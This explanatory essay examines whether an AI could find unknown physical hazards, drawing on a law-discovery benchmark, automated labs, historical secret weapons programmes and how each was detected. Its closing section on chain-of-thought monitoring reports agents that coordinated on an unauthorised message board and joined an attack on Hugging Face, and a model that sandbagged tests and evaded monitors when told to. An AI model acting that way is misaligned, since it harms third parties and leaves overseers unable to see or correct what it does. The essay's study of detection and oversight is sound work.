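*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI can find an unknown law when it can request data. The test used 22 simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours. In one, gravity periodically turns into repulsion. Others contain invisible matter, an extra dimension or a wind that pushes everything the same way.

The AI is told nothing about the law. In each round it chooses where to place test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them. The simulator returns their positions and velocities with some random error. After up to 16 rounds, the AI must submit a program that predicts the motion and a short explanation of the physics. It passes if the program predicts new trajectories to within a set error and a second AI gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10, using a human-written marking scheme. Each model had five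 attempts at every world.

| Model | Passed per attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts | Mean explanation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5 (best open model) | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 |

These scores can change quickly, as the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 shows, and both leading models ran at their default settings, which may understate what they can do. So the results are better evidence of what is difficult than of what the newest systems can achieve.

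Hidden structure caused most of the difficulty. Even the best models failed on worlds with invisible matter, an extra dimension or three secret kinds of particle. Wiemann and colleagues blame this mainly on too little experimenting. Two attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at the world with alternating gravity illustrate this. In the first, the model noticed that the velocities rose and fell, measured for much longer and found the rhythm. In the second, it guessed a simple attractive force from the early motion. It then measured over shorter and shorter times, in which the force hardly changed, so every new result agreed with its guess and it became confident of the wrong law.

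Accurate predictions did not guarantee the right law either. In a world where the force weakens unusually slowly with distance, Qwen3.5 proposed the familiar inverse-square law. Its predictions easily passed, but the law was wrong and would presumably fail at greater distances. GPT-5.5 had the smallest prediction errors of any model, but its explanations hardly improved after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust its numbers. Nuclear chemists before 1939 did something similar when they kept adding special assumptions to defend their claim that they had found new elements.

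The study also compared experiments that the AI chose with experiments at random positions. The random version is the closest to working from an archive, because the AI has to use whatever data it receives. Both leading models did better when they chose the experiments, while the open models did about equally well either way. A capable AI therefore does worse when it can only read existing data. This disadvantage could be larger with a real archive, because its experiments weren't designed for the question, or smaller, because a real archive holds so much data.

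The test also had somebody to mark the answers, which an AI searching for a real hazard would lack. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 22 worlds at least once in five attempts, but only about 53 per cent of its attempts at those 11 passed. An AI with five different answers and nobody to mark them would have to decide which to believe, and the usual way to decide is another experiment.

Wiemann and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. In NewtonBench, a set of 324 tasks based on altered versions of known laws, leading models solved about 30 per cent of the complex tasks, and even slight noise halved their performance. Ríos-García and colleagues examined the written reasoning of AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of cases, and in only 26 per cent of the records did they revise an idea because a result had refuted it.

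But the models could sometimes cope with bad data. In the world with the wind, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well when the random error was ten times larger than in the main tests. It had identified the problem and planned repeated measurements to average out the error.

These worlds are much simpler than a laboratory. They contain at most 35 particles, and no instrument is broken or badly calibrated. Physicists invented all the laws, mostly by adapting ideas from textbooks. An undiscovered law of nature might not resemble anything in the models' training data.

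### Results that needed a laboratory

Automated laboratories still do experiments, but need fewer people to do them. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 new compounds that computers had predicted to be stable, in 17 days. In 2024 Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that none of the 41 was new. They thought that about two-thirds were probably known materials whose atoms are mixed at random, not neatly ordered as the computer had predicted. In most cases the robots had made a material, but the software had misidentified it. An AI that ran a small hidden laboratory could make the same mistake and have nobody to correct it.

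In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied in *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, the discovery drew on years of laboratory work that no journal had published, so it is poor evidence of what an AI can find from published science.

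The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes result, alleging that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. The company denies this. Whether or not either complaint is true, an AI that scientists consult every day receives many results before anyone publishes them. If it could keep and combine results from different laboratories, it would have new measurements without running an experiment or placing an order.

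Turning knowledge into laboratory work is a separate problem. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a set of biology tasks with or without help from AI models. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI help completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, which in groups of about equal size means four people and five people respectively.

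So few participants succeeded that the trial probably could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. It also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. Still, nearly everyone failed with or without an AI to ask, which suggests that lack of information was not the main difficulty. We would expect this from Dennis's account of tacit knowledge among weapon designers. An AI that needs people to do physical work may have to find skilled people, who are more likely to understand what they are making.

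## How secret weapons programmes were noticed or missed

An AI that needs a measurement must get people or robots to make it, and history suggests that outsiders would notice this work only sometimes. Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers on a secret nuclear programme, and foreign governments learned how large it was only after defeating Iraq in a war.

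### Factories that Germany and Japan did not suspect

The United States hid an even larger project during the Second World War. The Manhattan Project had 125,310 active employees at its peak, according to Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, which draws on a once-secret report about hiring. Less than two years earlier, the project had existed mostly on paper. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts its cost through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars. The Bill of Rights Institute's *The Manhattan Project* explains that officials hid the expense from Congress by including it in the War Department's budget.

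Most of the Manhattan Project's money and labour went into making fuel for the bombs. The Oak Ridge site in Tennessee took 63 per cent of the spending, mostly for two uranium enrichment plants, according to figures Wellerstein gives on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most, according to a separate post on the blog (2013). That is less than 2 per cent of the project's peak workforce.

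Wellerstein says in Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?* that Germany had no idea it was in a race, though its physicists had plenty of reason to wonder. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that in April 1939 *The New York Times* reported scientists' claims that a small amount of uranium could wreck New York. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German work, wrote after the war that news of American military money for atomic research had reached Germany at about the time war broke out. The American military had not yet provided any, so if his memory was right, German officials heard about an American project before one existed and later failed to notice the actual project.

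In August 1945 Britain was holding Heisenberg and nine other German scientists in a country house fitted with hidden microphones. When Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe it. Japanese physicists had made a similar misjudgement in 1943, when they advised their navy that even the United States could probably not build a bomb in time for the war. Both groups understood fission but underestimated how much industry the Americans would devote to it, so they had little reason to look for the factories.

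### The articles that stopped

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the American project by reading scientific journals, before construction had begun at Oak Ridge. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, according to the Nuclear Museum. Two years later, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he got hold of some recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from them. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* reports that he concluded Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. The authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

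*Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, held back papers during the war, which left a gap in published research. APS News (2024) describes letters from April 1946 about releasing the withheld papers.

Flerov was right, but his evidence was weaker than the story suggests. Many physicists had moved to radar and other war work, which would also have reduced the number of nuclear papers. He also could not tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got. Soviet spies had already reported on the British bomb work in 1941, so it is hard to tell how much his letter added.

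His inference depended on fission having been an active subject. Physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on it in 1939, so readers could see when they stopped. An AI working on a question that nobody had written about would leave no such gap, though one might appear later if human scientists learned of the hazard and agreed to stop publishing on related subjects.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

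Biological work can look much more ordinary than uranium enrichment. The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme from about 1928 and began a much larger one around 1972, the year it signed the treaty banning such weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked under civilian cover, including Biopreparat, ostensibly a pharmaceutical organisation.

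*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how little outsiders knew even about the early programme. In 1938 a Soviet marshal boasted in public that his country was "fully prepared" to use bacteriological weapons, which his superiors considered a gross indiscretion. Western agencies learned little more before the war. After 1941, German intelligence officers learned a good deal by questioning Soviet prisoners, though some of it was wrong. The programme that began in the 1970s was more secret than the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal.

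In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026), but the true figures are unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

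The first report abroad appeared six months later, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks and what looked like decontamination trucks around the compound, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city. The United States had held this evidence for months, but no one had recognised what it meant.

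Soviet officials blamed the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. American analysts believed that people had first inhaled spores and that others had later fallen ill from eating infected cattle, because deaths continued for nearly two months. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and he doubted this account. He pointed out that there was no evidence of the intestinal disease that bad meat would cause. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had also noticed nothing unusual. Another American accusation of the period, that Soviet allies had used a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, turned out to lack support. In 1988 Meselson called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax.

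Meselson changed his mind after President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992 and let him investigate on site. Autopsy samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson's team mapped where the victims had been and found nearly all of them in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. Rediscovered studies from the 1950s also showed that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause illness, which explained the late deaths without any infected meat. An AI system that had read those studies might have corrected the American theory much earlier, but it could not have drawn the map without the victims' addresses.

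Even then, outsiders disagreed about what the accident showed about the programme. Meselson estimated a very small release, which left open the possibility of permitted defensive research. American specialists thought the release must have been hundreds of times larger. Other evidence has since supported the specialists' view of the site's purpose, and *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) describes it as an industrial production facility.

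### Two men who left

Western governments learned the size of the Soviet programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, followed in 1992. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he calls it the largest and most advanced biological warfare establishment in the world. He had reasons to stress its importance, but Pasechnik had independently described something similar. Zilinskas notes that the official documents are still secret and that the Biopreparat scientists who talked never had access to the highest-level decisions.

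The Soviet biological weapons programme employed as many as 65,000 people by some estimates, but the first known defection from Biopreparat didn't come until 1989. If the workforce averaged 30,000 (a figure invented for illustration) from 1972 until then, its employees worked about half a million person-years before that defection. At that rate, a project with ten staff would have one defection every 50,000 years. One case can't establish such a rate, though, and the Soviet Union watched its scientists closely and made it hard for them to leave. Los Alamos, with far fewer people, had at least three Soviet spies within about three years.

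### Iraq's old-fashioned machines

A nuclear programme should be easier to find because it needs big plants. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraq spent $5 billion to $10 billion on equipment and personnel in the decade before the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, UN inspectors found a factory for separating uranium with electromagnets, which had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from enough material for a bomb.

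Iraq had already accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but these covered the nuclear material and sites that it declared. The 1991 inspections went further because the ceasefire required Iraq to open its weapons work to inspectors. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), Iraqi staff readily led inspectors to enriched uranium fuel that the staff had buried in farmland during the bombing, but in June the authorities refused an inspection team access to some sites.

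Outside experts had suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, and most expected it to use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter uranium from the heavier. Iraq was using centrifuges, but it also had calutrons, electromagnetic machines of the type that the United States had used at Oak Ridge in the 1940s. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that American analysts had discounted calutrons as slow and inefficient. The method had been public for decades and had supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

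In *Iraq's calutrons*, the physicist Gsponer (2001) writes that he had concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use calutrons. His claim is hard to check because he says he wrote his report on it only in 1995, four years after inspectors had proved that Iraq was using them. It is plausible, though, since someone who took this old method seriously would have known which questions and purchases to watch for, while most analysts were watching for fewer signs.

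Before the 2003 war, the American and British governments made the opposite mistake. They were convinced that Iraq was hiding active weapons programmes, but inspectors later found none. The experience of 1991 had rightly taught people that a lack of evidence proved little, but it also made weak evidence look stronger than it was.

### A building near the Euphrates

The Syrian case is better documented, because American officials explained it step by step to reporters in April 2008. The Federation of American Scientists' *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) is a transcript of that briefing. From 2001 onwards, the officials had information about dealings between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrians, which they later judged had started in about 1997. By 2003 they thought the dealings were probably nuclear, but did not know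 what the two countries were doing or where. In 2005 they received indications of a project in one region of eastern Syria.

Analysts searched satellite pictures of the region and found a large building in a remote place. Its exterior was already complete, and they could not tell what it was for. It had none of the outward signs they associated with a reactor, such as a massive power supply, ventilation or cooling system.

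The decisive evidence of Syria's secret reactor arrived in the spring of 2007. It included dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building, some during construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and openings to satellite pictures, and the arrangement of the reactor's tubes to that of a North Korean reactor. According to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*, the head of Israel's intelligence service brought the news to the White House that April. Israel bombed the building on 6 September, before the Syrians had loaded any fuel.

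The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, later called the intelligence work on Syria's Al Kibar reactor an excellent example of how his agency tackles such problems (statement reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar*, 2008). It was a narrow success. Construction had probably begun in 2001, and by August 2007 the reactor needed no more visible work before it could start, although officials thought weeks or months of testing were likely. President Assad denied that it was a reactor and called it "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor.

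Older information about the two countries' contacts made sense only once analysts knew what to look for. One of the officials said that learning something new "doesn't just illuminate the future; it illuminates the past". The analysts also had a known reactor to compare with the photographs. Nobody could make that comparison for a machine built to cause an effect science had not yet described.

### What each kind of work leaves to see

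| Programme | Scale | Early sign | When outsiders understood it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 employees at peak | Missing journal articles, 1942 | Soviet Union during the war; Germany and Japan in August 1945 |
| Soviet biological programme, from about 1972 | Nearly 50 civilian sites and 5 military ones | Deaths in Sverdlovsk, 1979 | From 1989, after about 17 years |
| Iraqi nuclear programme, from 1981 | About 27,000 staff | One physicist's suspicion, by his own account, 1979 | 1991, after about 10 years |
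| Syrian reactor, from 2001 | One main building | Contacts with North Korea | 2007, after about 6 years |

These delays probably make detection look quicker than it is, because the table cannot include programmes that nobody discovered. The delays also vary for reasons unrelated to the size of the work. The Syrian reactor was the smallest project in the table, but outsiders identified it sooner than they understood the much larger Soviet and Iraqi programmes, because somebody obtained photographs of it.

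Making nuclear fuel leaves the most visible evidence because it takes large buildings, a lot of electricity or cooling water, and equipment that few other industries buy. Even so, a satellite picture often shows only that a building exists, and someone still has to work out its purpose.

Biological weapons programmes leave less evidence, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can have similar equipment. According to Zilinskas, Soviet offensive and defensive work often took place in the same institutes. Sometimes outsiders first notice a programme because of an accident. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 infected people in the community. They studied seven in detail and found between 13 and 19 warning signs in each, such as an odd location or an unusual form of the disease. They identified these signs in retrospect, and propose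 using them to decide which outbreaks to investigate, not to prove where an outbreak started.

Design and calculation leave the least evidence. Los Alamos was a small part of the Manhattan Project, and the three designers in the Nth Country Experiment needed an office and a library. An AI needs computers, and large data centres are easy to see from the air, but they look the same from outside whatever their computers are calculating. Evidence of the calculation is in the operator's records, such as accounts, bills, stored files and logs of what each program did. So the operator is probably best placed to notice a dangerous calculation, and an inspector or a foreign government would have to ask the operator about it.

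### Orders to outside laboratories

An AI that needed one measurement might not need its own laboratory, since many companies and universities do experiments for paying customers. This work leaves different traces, because the laboratory normally has a written order, the customer's name, payment records, shipping papers for any samples, and the results. Its staff may also remember an unusual job. Many companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms.

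Such records are far more detailed than a picture of a roof. From a few of them, an investigator who already had a suspicion could learn what somebody had measured, when and for whom. American officials had similar evidence in the Syrian case. They reported that North Koreans had been buying equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site in 2002, but it took them another five years to identify the site's purpose.

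An important order is hard to recognise when it arrives. A list of dangerous organisms can include only those already known to be dangerous, so a hidden hazard would not be on it. Nobody directly told the physicists at Oak Ridge why their nitrogen measurement mattered, and laboratory staff who received a similar order today might see nothing strange about it. An automated laboratory would have fewer people to wonder about the order, though its machines would log each step.

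### Whether anyone can watch an AI think

A physicist's private thoughts leave no record, but many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Developers call this text the chain of thought and use other AI systems to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. If it faithfully reflected how a system reached its conclusions, an AI's search for hidden hazards would be easier to follow than a human's. Two events in 2026, neither involving physical research, bear on how far people can rely on the chain of thought.

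The first was a security test. In July OpenAI was running many agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent investigators afterwards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, 12 days after the first message on the board, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.

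The investigators could later see what the agents had done by reading the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But there was so much text that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and a small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI had the records before it knew there was anything to look for, just as the American analysts in 1979 had the satellite pictures.

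The other event was OpenAI's statement, in its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

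OpenAI noted that most of these results came from tests in which people had instructed the model to hide something, and that in other tests Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. The company found no evidence that the model hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and thought that its ability to evade monitors might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, that ability would matter less for a long physical calculation than for a simple act of sabotage. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, though a company has little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

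A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers called monitoring models' reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as using looped Transformers, which pass data through the same part of the network repeatedly before producing any text. Some outside experts expect monitoring to get harder. They feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all, but they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra itself harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

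Even if people could read an AI's reasoning, false alarms could far outnumber real discoveries. Suppose that one transcript in a million contains a dangerous discovery, and that a monitor flags 99 per cent of dangerous transcripts and 1 per cent of harmless ones (the figures are invented). It would flag about 10,000 transcripts in every million, and only about one of those would be dangerous. A second monitor that made different mistakes could shorten the list considerably, but someone would still have to understand the physics in the remaining transcripts.

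Existing monitors mostly look for signs that a system is breaking rules or deceiving people. An AI that came across a hazard while answering an ordinary question about hot gases might do neither. Its reasoning could be complete, honest and open to any reader, yet still look like routine physics to everyone who checked it.
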